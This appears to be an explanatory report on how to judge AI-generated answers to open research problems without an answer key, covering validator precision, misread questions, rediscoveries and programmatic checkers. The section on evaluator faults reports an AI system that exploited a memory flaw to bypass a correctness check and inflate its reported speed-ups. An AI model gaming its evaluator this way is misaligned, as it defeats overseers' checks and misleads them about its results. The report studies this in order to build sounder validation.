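# Judging answers to open research problems when there is no answer key

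## What can be known about an answer nobody has

An open research problem is a question that nobody has yet answered, such as a conjecture without a proof, an effect without an explanation, or a design that engineers want but cannot find. AI systems now propose answers to such questions. Exams and most AI benchmarks compare each response with an answer that an expert wrote beforehand, but an open problem has no answer key. Whoever receives a proposed answer must therefore use indirect evidence to decide whether to accept it, reject it or spend more effort on it. That evidence might be a machine-checked proof, another model's verdict, or the opinion of a specialist who has spent a week studying the argument.

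A *candidate answer* is a proposed solution whose correctness nobody yet knows. *Ground truth* is whether it is correct, regardless of how anyone finds out. A *validator* is any procedure that scores, passes or rejects candidates without a reference answer. Most validators measure a *proxy signal*, such as agreement among several attempts, which tends to accompany correctness but doesn't guarantee it.

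*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem formally. A generator, normally a language model, receives a question Q and produces candidates C₁ to C_N. Ideally, an *oracle* O(Q, C) would return 1 for a fully correct candidate and 0 for any other. Since no oracle is available, a validator V(Q, C) scores each candidate instead, and the one with the highest score is selected. Unlike O, which is right by definition, V can score candidates wrongly.

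### The same problem in software testing

Programmers had to judge outputs without an answer key long before language models existed. They call any means of telling whether a program's output is correct an oracle. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Nontestable Programs* (1982) describes programs that have no oracle, or whose oracle exists in principle but takes too much work to use. Much scientific software is of this sort because people write it to find a number they don't have. One remedy is to have someone else write a second program to the same specification. If the two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove them right, since both programmers may have made the same mistake.

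Weyuker also observed that testers can often recognise a wrong output without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a site on software testing, illustrates this with the cosine function, whose values all lie between −1 and 1. A tester can therefore reject 4.2 as the cosine of 72 without knowing the correct value. An output of 0.5 would pass the same check, but it is also wrong, whether 72 is in degrees or radians. Passing more fallible checks like this one does not prove that an output is correct.

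### Ranking, filtering and certifying

People want three things from a validator. *Ranking* orders the candidates so that an expert with limited time can read the most promising one. *Filtering* discards candidates bad enough to ignore. *Certifying* establishes that a candidate is correct, so that other people can build on it without checking it again. Filtering needs only a necessary condition, one that every correct answer satisfies, like the bound on the cosine, but certifying needs a sufficient condition, which is much harder to find for most research questions.

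Ranking candidate answers correctly doesn't establish that the best one is correct. The selection rule above always picks a winner, even if all the candidates are wrong. Adding ten points to every score wouldn't change their order, so the order doesn't show whether even the best candidate is good enough.

Son and colleagues' validator scores a candidate answer by how much it helps a model solve related problems with known answers. They tested it on research-level mathematics problems, each with nine model-written candidates, chosen so that four were correct and five were wrong. The best version ranked a correct candidate first 76% of the time, compared with 44% for a random pick. That is good ranking, but someone with a real open problem has no assurance that four in nine candidates are correct. In one case history from the same paper, two mathematicians reported that about 80% of the arguments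 ChatGPT gave them were incorrect. If a problem is beyond the model's reach, all the candidates will be wrong, and the validator will still rank one of them first.

The usual measure of ranking is the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%, and the validator just described reached 79.6%. Because the AUC compares candidates in pairs, it does not depend on how many are correct or wrong. This makes it convenient for comparing validators, but also easy to read too much into. Suppose a pool holds one correct candidate and 99 wrong ones, and a validator has an AUC of 80%. Each wrong candidate has a 20% chance of outscoring the correct one, so on average about 20 of them rank above it.

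*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly adopts the more modest aim of filtering. It combines 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites with model-based checks on proposed answers. The checks are mainly meant to rule out false answers before a human expert reviews the rest. Nie and colleagues therefore prefer the word "validator" to "judge" or "verifier".

### What a pass is worth

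How much confidence a pass deserves depends on three quantities. The *base rate* p is the share of candidates that are correct before any check. *Recall* r is the share of correct candidates that the validator accepts. The false-pass rate f is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Of all the candidates, a fraction pr are correct and get through, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and get through. *Precision*, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, is therefore

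precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Take a validator that accepts 90% of correct candidates and only 10% of wrong ones, and give it 1,000 candidates at a time.

| Base rate | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The validator is the same in every row. Only the difficulty of the problems changes, and when they are hard enough, most of the candidates that a respectable validator accepts are wrong. Equivalently, the odds that an accepted candidate is correct equal the odds before the check multiplied by r/f, which is 9 here. Reaching 90% precision from a base rate of 1% would require a ratio of 891, which at the same recall means accepting only about one in every thousand wrong candidates.

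Figures from Nie and colleagues fit the formula. They could not measure precision on questions without answers, so they used a *surrogate set* of several models' answers to 500 hard exam questions, whose solutions they withheld from the validators. Their published rates imply that 65 of the 500 answers were correct, a base rate of 13%. The most precise validator, which required two models to agree through several rounds of checks, accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were right, giving a precision of 40% and a recall of about 25%. When a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was asked only whether each answer was correct, it accepted about 445 of the 500 with a precision of 13.3%, about the same precision as accepting every answer.

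Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can be misleading. In the same results, the most precise validator had an accuracy of 85.4%, but a rule that rejected every answer would have scored 87% without finding any correct ones.

Of the 144 unsolved questions for which a model's answer had passed a validator of this kind, human reviewers had examined 91 and confirmed correct answers to 10. These are 2025 models, and today's would presumably be better at both answering and validating. It is still natural to expect a smaller share of answers to be correct on questions that people have tried and failed to answer.

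Whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one depends on what the judging is for. Nie and colleagues put precision ahead of recall, partly because wrong answers to hard questions often look promising and partly because each false pass uses up an expert's time. A mathematician looking for one usable idea among fifty attempts might well favor recall, and accept many bad attempts to avoid missing the useful one.

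### What could settle the matter

Research answers differ in what it would take to establish them, and the difference limits what any validator can do.

Some answers are explicit objects. A single counterexample disproves a conjecture about all cases, and anyone who has the counterexample can compute whether it works. Son and colleagues mention one that mathematicians found with a model's help in late 2025. It doesn't matter whether the object came from a theory or a lucky guess. However, an object may prove only part of a claim. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. A drawing of an arrangement proves that a hexagon of some size is big enough, but it doesn't prove that a smaller one would fail, because that is a claim about every possible arrangement.

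A statement about every case needs a proof. A proof is correct if each step follows from what came before, and in principle a reader can check this without equipment. But written proofs leave steps out, and one researcher cited by Son and colleagues found that GPT-5 had skipped details that sometimes took days to fill in. Proof assistants such as Lean remove this uncertainty by checking every step of a proof written in a formal language, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one.

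An empirical claim is about how the world behaves, so it has to be settled by observation. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a population. Even then, the result has a margin of error, and a better study may overturn it.

Conceptual arguments are the hardest to classify. They include analyses of what a term should mean, arguments about what a rational agent ought to do, and judgements about which hypothesis deserves a year's work. A critic can filter out some bad arguments by showing that they contradict themselves or ignore a known objection, but no agreed procedure can certify that an argument is correct. The nearest substitute is the considered opinion of experts, which is also a proxy signal.

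Research output usually mixes parts that need different kinds of checking. A machine learning paper may contain code that either runs or crashes, measurements that another laboratory could repeat, and a claim that the measurements answer the question in the title. Checking that the code runs does not show whether that claim is true.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Anyone who builds a validator hopes that judging an answer takes less ability than finding it, and often it does. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of factoring. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and publishes the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Wei adds the example of sudoku, where a solver has to try many possibilities but a checker only has to read the grid once.

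Theoretical computer science has a precise version of this idea. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check within such a bound. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022), written for the Clay Mathematics Institute, sets out the question of whether the two classes are the same. Most experts believe they differ, which would mean that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

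The belief that P and NP differ gives only limited support to the general hope that checking is easier than solving, because NP consists, by definition, of problems with easily checked evidence. For other tasks, checking can be harder. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also points to tasks that take about as much effort to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where the checker more or less repeats the sum.

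But the judge need not handle every conceivable program. She can accept only programs that obviously stop or come with a proof that they stop, and send back the rest. Mathematics has long put the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. How hard an answer is to judge can therefore depend heavily on what is submitted with it. For example, there is no known quick method, in general, for telling whether a huge number is the product of exactly two primes, but checking is easy if the two primes are supplied.

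The policy lowers recall, because it sends back true answers that lack checkable support along with the false ones. It also works better for showing that an argument has a fault than for showing that it has none. Once a critic points to a broken step, others can usually see that it is broken, but confirming that no step is broken means checking the whole argument, including its unstated assumptions. Wei notes that preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests can make checking easier, but an open problem has no answer key. Whether models judge answers better than they solve problems has to be measured, and Nie and colleagues found that judging improved faster as models grew stronger.

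### Why the question has become pressing

Candidate answers used to be scarce because each one took a researcher months. Models can now produce them quickly, and OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a single model on one day in October 2026. Generating so many candidates also makes the success rate harder to see. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many generated papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. A reader who sees one accepted paper does not know whether it came from two attempts or two hundred, and so cannot judge how much weight to give the acceptance.

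The supply of answers is growing fastest where there are good ways to check them. Wei argues that it is easier to train a model on a task the more verifiable the task is, because training needs a quick and reliable score for each attempt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

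Part of their evidence is a study by Kirgis and colleagues, which gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, because the agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers had raised many of the same faults during the work and never recommended acceptance, so they worked as a filter in this case. The agents responded to the reviews mostly by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, though the scores were so low that a small misjudgement is unlikely to explain the rejections.

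The evaluation group METR found similar results in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is directly relevant to validators because model judges score arguments.

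Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. In Todd's view, verifiability is a matter of degree, skill carries over from checkable work to less checkable work, and models are only a couple of years behind on the latter. Todd allows that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than average. If Todd is right, the base rate of correct answers to open-ended problems will rise, and validators' precision will rise with it even if the validators don't improve. Someone would still have to grade a sample of those answers to confirm this.

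## Settling what was asked and whether it is already answered

A reviewer can do the easiest part of the work before reading the argument. She writes down exactly what the question is, which trivial cases don't count and what would count as an answer. Then she checks whether anyone has already answered it. Neither task requires an opinion about the candidate answer, and either can make further checking pointless.

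### Fixing the question

One entry in *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, shows how much a short question can leave out. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and John Selfridge asked whether a distinct covering system can have only odd moduli. A covering system is a set of conditions, such as "leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3", such that every whole number meets at least one of them. The divisors are the moduli, and "distinct" means no two are the same.

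Read literally, the question has a trivial answer, because every whole number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 1, and 1 is odd. Even if 1 is excluded, the answer is still trivial when infinitely many conditions are allowed, because one can go through the whole numbers in turn and give each its own condition with a new odd modulus. Mathematicians often don't state that a covering system is finite and that its moduli exceed 1, because they take both for granted. A model searching for something it can prove may settle on one of the trivial readings.

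The reviewer also has to decide in advance what would count as an answer. Here an explicit list of conditions is enough to show that the answer is yes, but showing that it is no takes a proof. Proving that no such system has fewer than ten moduli would be progress, but it wouldn't settle the question.

Whether a problem is open can also depend on which assumptions are allowed. *OpenFrontiers* excludes Vaught's conjecture, a well-known question in logic, because the version in its source follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis. That version says, roughly, that the number of countable structures satisfying a theory is either countable or as large as the set of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms neither prove nor refute, says that no size lies between those two, so assuming it settles this version immediately.

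### What "open" meant in October 2025

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems Erdős posed and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open", along with partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all open for decades. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil's post has since disappeared.

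GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Bloom explained, in a reply quoted by Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), that "open" on the site only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it." A month later, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Sellke accurately described the result as locating previously published solutions to ten problems. They explained that this was worth doing because Erdős's problems are scattered across many disorganised sources, and mathematicians had wasted effort on some that were already solved.

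The error in Weil's post was about whether the proofs were new, so checking all ten line by line would not have revealed it.

One earlier paper with the same result is enough to show that an answer isn't new, but failing to find such a paper doesn't prove that it is. An empty search is stronger evidence if it was wide and there is a record of where and when people looked. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says that none of the 68 Erdős problems in its benchmark had a known solution as of August 2026. It reasons that a model whose training data ends before then cannot have learned one. A dated claim is a better basis for that conclusion than an undated "open", but a paper that people overlooked could still be in the training data.

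### From 700 problems to five

Google DeepMind soon went through Bloom's list systematically. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave 700 problems marked as open to Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The model's own checks filtered the answers, and human experts then assessed those that remained.

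| What remained | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Candidate answers returned | 212 |
| Candidates that reviewers could grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the question as intended | 13 |
| Also apparently new | 5 |

More than two thirds of the graded candidate answers were wrong. Of the 63 that were technically correct, 50 did not answer the intended question. Of the 13 that did, eight addressed problems already solved in the literature.

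The precision of Aletheia's own checking therefore depends on the standard an answer must meet. It was 31.5% when answers only had to be mathematically correct, 6.5% when they also had to address the intended question, and 2.5% when they also had to be new. About 92% of the mathematically correct answers in this sweep either misread the question or rediscovered a known result.

Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. This helps explain the odds, because if few people have looked at a question, nobody may have noticed a mistake in its wording or a solution in another field. The odds should be better for famous problems, which many people have studied, and for stronger models. OpenAI had released machine-checked results on ten open problems by August 2026, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical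 Research* (2026).

Even the last figure in the table, the number of new solutions, has changed. Within a week of posting their paper, Feng and colleagues reclassified their answer to Problem 935 as a rediscovery, which reduced the count to five. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* puts the count at four.

### Three findings and their evidence

A reviewer can tell whether a proof is correct by checking its steps. Whether it answers the question depends on what the person asking meant, so the reviewer has to look for evidence in the original papers and later discussion, and consult specialists. To judge whether the proof is new, the reviewer needs to know what others have already done. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, therefore examines separately how each result was checked and where it came from.

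Problem 397 shows the difference between the first finding and the third. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, including this one, and another system, Aristotle, translated them into Lean. Problem 397 turned out to be an exercise from the 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aletheia solved it too, and Feng and colleagues list that solution as an independent rediscovery. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed that the problem had already been solved. A search of research journals might also have missed this, since the earlier solution that Feng and colleagues cite is a post on a problem-solving forum.

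Problem 75 shows how hard it can be to pin down the intended question. It concerns infinite graphs, which are infinite sets of points with lines joining some pairs. The *chromatic number* of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to give every two joined points different colours. An *independent set* is a set of points with no lines between them. The problem as listed was to find a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but whose finite parts all contain large independent sets. Specifically, for every ε > 0, any part with n points must contain an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points once n is large enough.

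Aletheia started from a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any finite part that needs k ≥ 3 colours has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points. A part with n points therefore needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. In such a colouring, the most common colour covers at least n / (log₂ log₂ n + 3) points, no two of which are joined. The double logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of n, so this number exceeds n^(1−ε) for large n, as required.

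The proof is correct, and experts already knew that the result followed from Lambie-Hanson's theorem. A second DeepMind model answered a stronger question, with an independent set that always contains at least a quarter of the points. One step was invalid, but Feng and colleagues repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis. They later found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi. They could not tell from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or reproduced it from its training data, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

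Then outside experts told them that the listed problem was not the intended one. Bloom's site had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated his own problem. He had stated it correctly in the 1982 paper and in another from 1995. The stronger version, for example, should have required the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, but the second model's graph has 2^ℵ₁, which is always more. Nobody could have found this error by checking the proof, because the proof answers the question as written. Problem 75 is not among the thirteen.

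Settling the question first would have saved reviewers time, but the case also shows that one attempt may not be enough, because people sometimes notice a gap in a question only when an answer relies on it.

### Signs of a misread question

The most obvious warning sign is an answer much too easy for the problem's reputation. Feng and colleagues mention Problem 124, where the flaw in the wording was easier to spot because the solution followed trivially from known results. Ease is weaker evidence when few people have worked on a problem, since some neglected questions are easy.

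An argument deserves suspicion if it depends on an extreme case, such as an empty set, a modulus of 1, or an infinite list where people expected a finite one. So does a proof that never uses one of the problem's conditions. The condition may be unnecessary, but the solver may also have changed the question so that the condition no longer matters. A candidate answer may also add an assumption, as the repaired proof for Problem 75 did, and so answer a weaker question.

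Reviewers can also test the wording of the problem. If it appears in several papers, they can compare the versions, which would have exposed the trouble with Problem 75. They can also apply the same definitions to a simpler case whose answer is known. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problems written for proof assistants, includes easier variants partly for this purpose, since a disproof of a variant known to be true suggests that a definition is misstated. If a specialist is available, the quickest test is often to show her the candidate's reading of the question, without the proof, and ask whether anyone wanted that question answered.

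### A dispute over priority

In biology, too, one of the three findings can hold without the others. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its model Claude "autonomously discovered" the enzyme system, with only high-level direction from scientists. Researchers first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of a gene-editing technology, as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours examining some 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

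One of these systems, found in viruses that infect bacteria, combines a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long array of repeated DNA. Earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, so Anthropic claims only the array and the partner gene as new. The agent compared the system with known families and searched the literature before reporting it as new, according to 张's *总编辑圈点* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

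Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes the same pattern. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes him telling CNN, "It is essentially the same finding." Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction contributed much more to the search than the word "autonomous" suggests.

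Anthropic denies having learned from Mestre's conversations, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The company can point to a technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, to support its claim of autonomy. In it, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that session transcripts show Claude finding the system by examining DNA sequences directly and recognising the odd repeats. Such transcripts are good evidence of what happened during the run, but weaker evidence of what the model had learned beforehand. Feng and colleagues had the same difficulty with their logs.

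Neither side disputes that the pattern exists. Anthropic's scientists also found that the array produces distinct short RNA molecules when one of the viruses infects its host, though nobody yet knows what the system does. If Mestre did find the pattern independently, his work makes it more credible but weakens Anthropic's claim to have been first. The agent's literature search could not have settled who was first, because it could not find unpublished results.

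Other biologists object to the word "discovery". One widely shared post, also described in *Media Monitor*, argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. This disagreement is about what counts as an answer, so evidence about who saw the pattern first would not resolve it. Dated copies of Mestre's drafts could show whether he described the array before September 2026. An investigator would need the model's training data and the agents' full instructions to find out whether his work influenced the search.

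## Answers that a computation or an experiment can test

Once a reviewer has settled exactly what the question is and found no earlier answer, she can consider whether a program could test the candidate answer. Some answers are their own *certificate*, meaning that anyone can confirm them by calculation without trusting the person or model that produced them.

A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Hadamard's conjecture, from 1893, is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. According to *A 64-modular Hadamard matrix of order 668* (Eliahou, 2025), 668 had been the smallest unsettled size since 2005. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a matrix of that size on X, which he and two other people had found with Claude. The post contained the matrix but didn't explain how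 they found it. *New Hadamard matrices* (2026), a blog post, describes checking the matrix on a phone with about 20 lines of Python.

The program multiplies the matrix H by its transpose Hᵀ, which is H with its rows and columns swapped. The product should have 668 in every diagonal position and 0 everywhere else. The program must also check that every entry of H is 1 or −1. Without this check, a trivial matrix with √668 along the diagonal and 0 everywhere else would pass.

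Eliahou's own matrix satisfies a weaker condition. Its entries are all 1 or −1, but the off-diagonal entries of the product only have to be multiples of 64. Mathematicians counted that as progress, though it left the question about size 668 open. Alpöge's matrix settles that question but not Hadamard's conjecture, which covers infinitely many sizes.

### Freivalds' test

Multiplying two 668-by-668 matrices takes about 300 million multiplications, which a modern computer can do quickly. For much larger matrices, checking a product by repeating the multiplication can take as much computation as the original work. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check it.

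Suppose someone claims that AB = C, where all three are n × n matrices. Computing AB by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. A checker can instead toss a coin for each of n positions to make a column r of 0s and 1s, compute Br, multiply the result by A, and compare this with Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, and the trial needs three such products, so it takes 3n². For n = 10,000 that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

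If C is correct, the two columns always match. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry. Call it d, and say that it stands in row i and column j. The trial misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the entry in row i, which equals

d·rⱼ + (terms that do not involve rⱼ)

With all the other coin tosses fixed, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this total by d, so the total cannot be zero for both values. At least one of the two equally likely values of rⱼ therefore exposes the error, and the trial misses it with probability at most 1/2. Twenty trials with independent coin tosses all miss it with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, which is 1 in 1,048,576.

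This test has a recall of 100% and a false-pass rate below one in a million. Even if only 1% of the submitted products were correct, a product that passed would be correct with odds of more than 10,000 to 1. Freivalds' bound is proved for every wrong C, whereas most validators' error rates are measured on a surrogate set and may change when the problems get harder.

The proof assumes that the submitter cannot predict the coin tosses. Someone who knew that two positions of r would both be 1 could pick a row of C, add 1 in one of the corresponding columns and subtract 1 in the other, and the errors would cancel. The arithmetic also has to be exact. Computers usually round decimals, so the two columns being compared may differ slightly even when C is correct. The checker then has to allow a small discrepancy, which can let through a wrong C with small enough errors.

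### Open problems that come with a checker

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*: Open Problems, which began in January 2026 with 14 problems, is a benchmark of questions whose answers a program can check. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board decides whether they matter enough to include. Even for the lowest of its four grades of importance, a problem must be at least ten years old and two independent teams must have worked on it. Each problem has its own checking program, called a verifier. Some verifiers only substitute whole numbers into an equation, while others need specialised mathematical software.

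This requirement excludes most of mathematics. Dan Romik, one of the editors, points out in the Epoch AI board's commentary that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would fit the format but a proof would not. OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts give a rough idea of how much the requirement excludes. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 problems on which OpenAI reported solutions or progress. Other results may also contain objects that a program could check, and some of the counterexamples may need a proof that they work.

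The format also makes failure hard to interpret, because a model may fail only because the problem cannot be solved as posed. The required object may not exist, which a verifier cannot confirm because it can only check whether a given object works. The object may also be too large for the verifier to handle. Based on rough guesses about each problem, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that the share of such unsolvable problems is very likely more than 10% and probably less than 40%.

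According to the change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the benchmark had grown to 50 problems by the end of July 2026. In August Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard matrix of size 668 as solved by AI. That month it also recorded a solution to another prominent problem, which asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form a group called M₂₃. Anyone can check the polynomial, but the check doesn't show who thought of it. Epoch AI first credited the solution to humans, because its authors could not separate their own ideas from the AI's. In September it added a "human + AI" label for collaborations that would probably have failed without AI.

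Passing a test also doesn't show that a result is important. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that a model resolved a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 but could not settle. The solution was still correct when Epoch AI later dropped the problem from the benchmark because, in hindsight, the problem fell short of the minimum standard of importance.

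### What a finite test leaves open

Sometimes mathematicians want a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can try them all. Epoch AI instead asks for an algorithm and runs it on a "challenge set" of numbers for which nobody has a construction and a brute-force search would take too long. If the algorithm succeeds on these, it probably uses a general method, because it is hard to see how else it could have succeeded. This is strong evidence, but someone still has to prove that the method works for every number.

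Another problem asked for a certain kind of surface with more than seven singular points, which are places where the surface isn't smooth. The problem's author believed that surfaces of this kind could have any number of singular points. Epoch AI's *Surface with a High Number of Singularities* describes a test in which, after each success, the model would have to produce a surface with even more of them. Ten successes would persuade Epoch AI that the model had a general recipe. Each surface would show that its own number of singular points is possible, but showing that the recipe works for any number would still take a proof.

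A pattern in number theory can hold for hundreds of millions of cases before it fails. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, among the whole numbers from 1 to any larger number, at least half have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The number 1 has no prime factors, so it counts as even. The conjecture first fails at 906,150,257, so a program that checked the first 900 million cases would have found no exception. A finite check proves a general statement only if a theorem shows that the remaining cases follow from those checked.

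Numerical agreement has a similar weakness. The benchmark HorizonMath, introduced in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), includes problems that ask for an exact formula for a quantity that computers can calculate only approximately. Its checker compares the value of the proposed formula with the known digits. But the digits can match even when the two quantities differ, either by accident or for some mathematical reason. For example, e raised to the power π√163 isn't a whole number, but it is within a trillionth of one. More digits would reveal the difference in this case, but no finite number of digits can prove two quantities equal unless a theorem establishes how many are enough.

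In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom raise several of these objections to both benchmarks, even though Adamczewski works at Epoch AI and Bloom is on one benchmark's editorial board. They quote HorizonMath's statement that accepted formulas are "best regarded as conjectures until proven". They also note that a solver could pass the digit comparison by writing the digits into the formula. HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers, so its check is only partly computational.

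### Searching with an evaluator

A program that can check one candidate answer can check many, so people also use such programs to search for answers. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works this way. A person supplies some starting code and an *evaluator*, a program that scores each attempt. A language model reads earlier high-scoring code and proposes changes. The system runs the new code, the evaluator scores the output, and the better versions go into a pool that supplies the model's next examples. The model usually writes code that constructs or searches for an answer instead of writing out the answer directly.

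The search needs a score that improves gradually, because almost every early attempt fails. For a Hadamard matrix, the evaluator might count how many pairs of rows break the rule. *New Hadamard matrices* guesses that Alpöge's team optimised some measure like this until an exact solution appeared. Only the exact solution is a certificate, because a matrix with one bad pair of rows is not a Hadamard matrix, even though it would score almost as well.

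One of AlphaEvolve's first results was on the kissing problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In eleven dimensions, the system found an arrangement of 593, one more than the record at the time. Two outer spheres don't overlap if their directions from the centre are at least 60° apart. A program that calculates those angles with rounded decimals may miss a tiny overlap, and a search that rewards tight packing will produce many arrangements that are very close to overlapping.

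DeepMind avoided the rounding by giving each sphere's direction as a point with whole-number coordinates. In the triangle formed by the centre and any two of these points, if the side between the two points is at least as long as each of the other sides, the angle at the centre is the largest and so must be at least 60°. The checker therefore only has to compare squared distances, which it can do exactly because they are whole numbers. This proves that 593 spheres fit, but not that 594 wouldn't.

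### When the evaluator is at fault

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that rewrote machine-learning code as CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The evaluator was supposed to confirm that each kernel gave the same output as the original code and then measure how fast it ran. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

Outsiders tried and failed to verify the speed-ups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's later statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The exploit let the system bypass the correctness check in a number of cases. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user had noticed the problem by examining some of the kernels.

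The evaluator gave faster kernels higher scores, and a kernel that skips part of the calculation can be very fast. The fault therefore tended to push broken kernels towards the top of the ranking, where people were most likely to look. A human programmer might never have come across this fault, but a search that tries thousands of variants and keeps the highest-scoring ones is much more likely to find it.

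The gains were suspiciously large, and other people's measurements did not match them. The most useful precaution is to test the winning candidate again with a second evaluator, written by someone else and never used in the search. It also helps to check beforehand that the evaluator rejects deliberately wrong answers. An evaluator that runs in the same memory as the code it tests is a poor choice, for much the same reason that Freivalds' coin tosses have to stay secret.

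Faults in a verifier can also lower recall by making it reject correct solutions. Epoch AI reviews the code of its verifiers and tests them on variants of the problems with known solutions. It still withdrew the surface problem and another about knots in July 2026, because their verifiers could not reliably recognise correct solutions. Wrong rejections may be harder to notice than false passes, which leave a candidate for someone to examine. Daniel Litt, another of the benchmark's editors, warns that some verifiers may test a weaker condition than the problem requires, or have a flaw that a model can exploit. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution.

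### Experiments

A program can predict whether a new protein will bind to its target, but researchers have to make the protein and measure its binding to confirm the prediction. This takes time and money, so they use computed scores to choose which designs to test.

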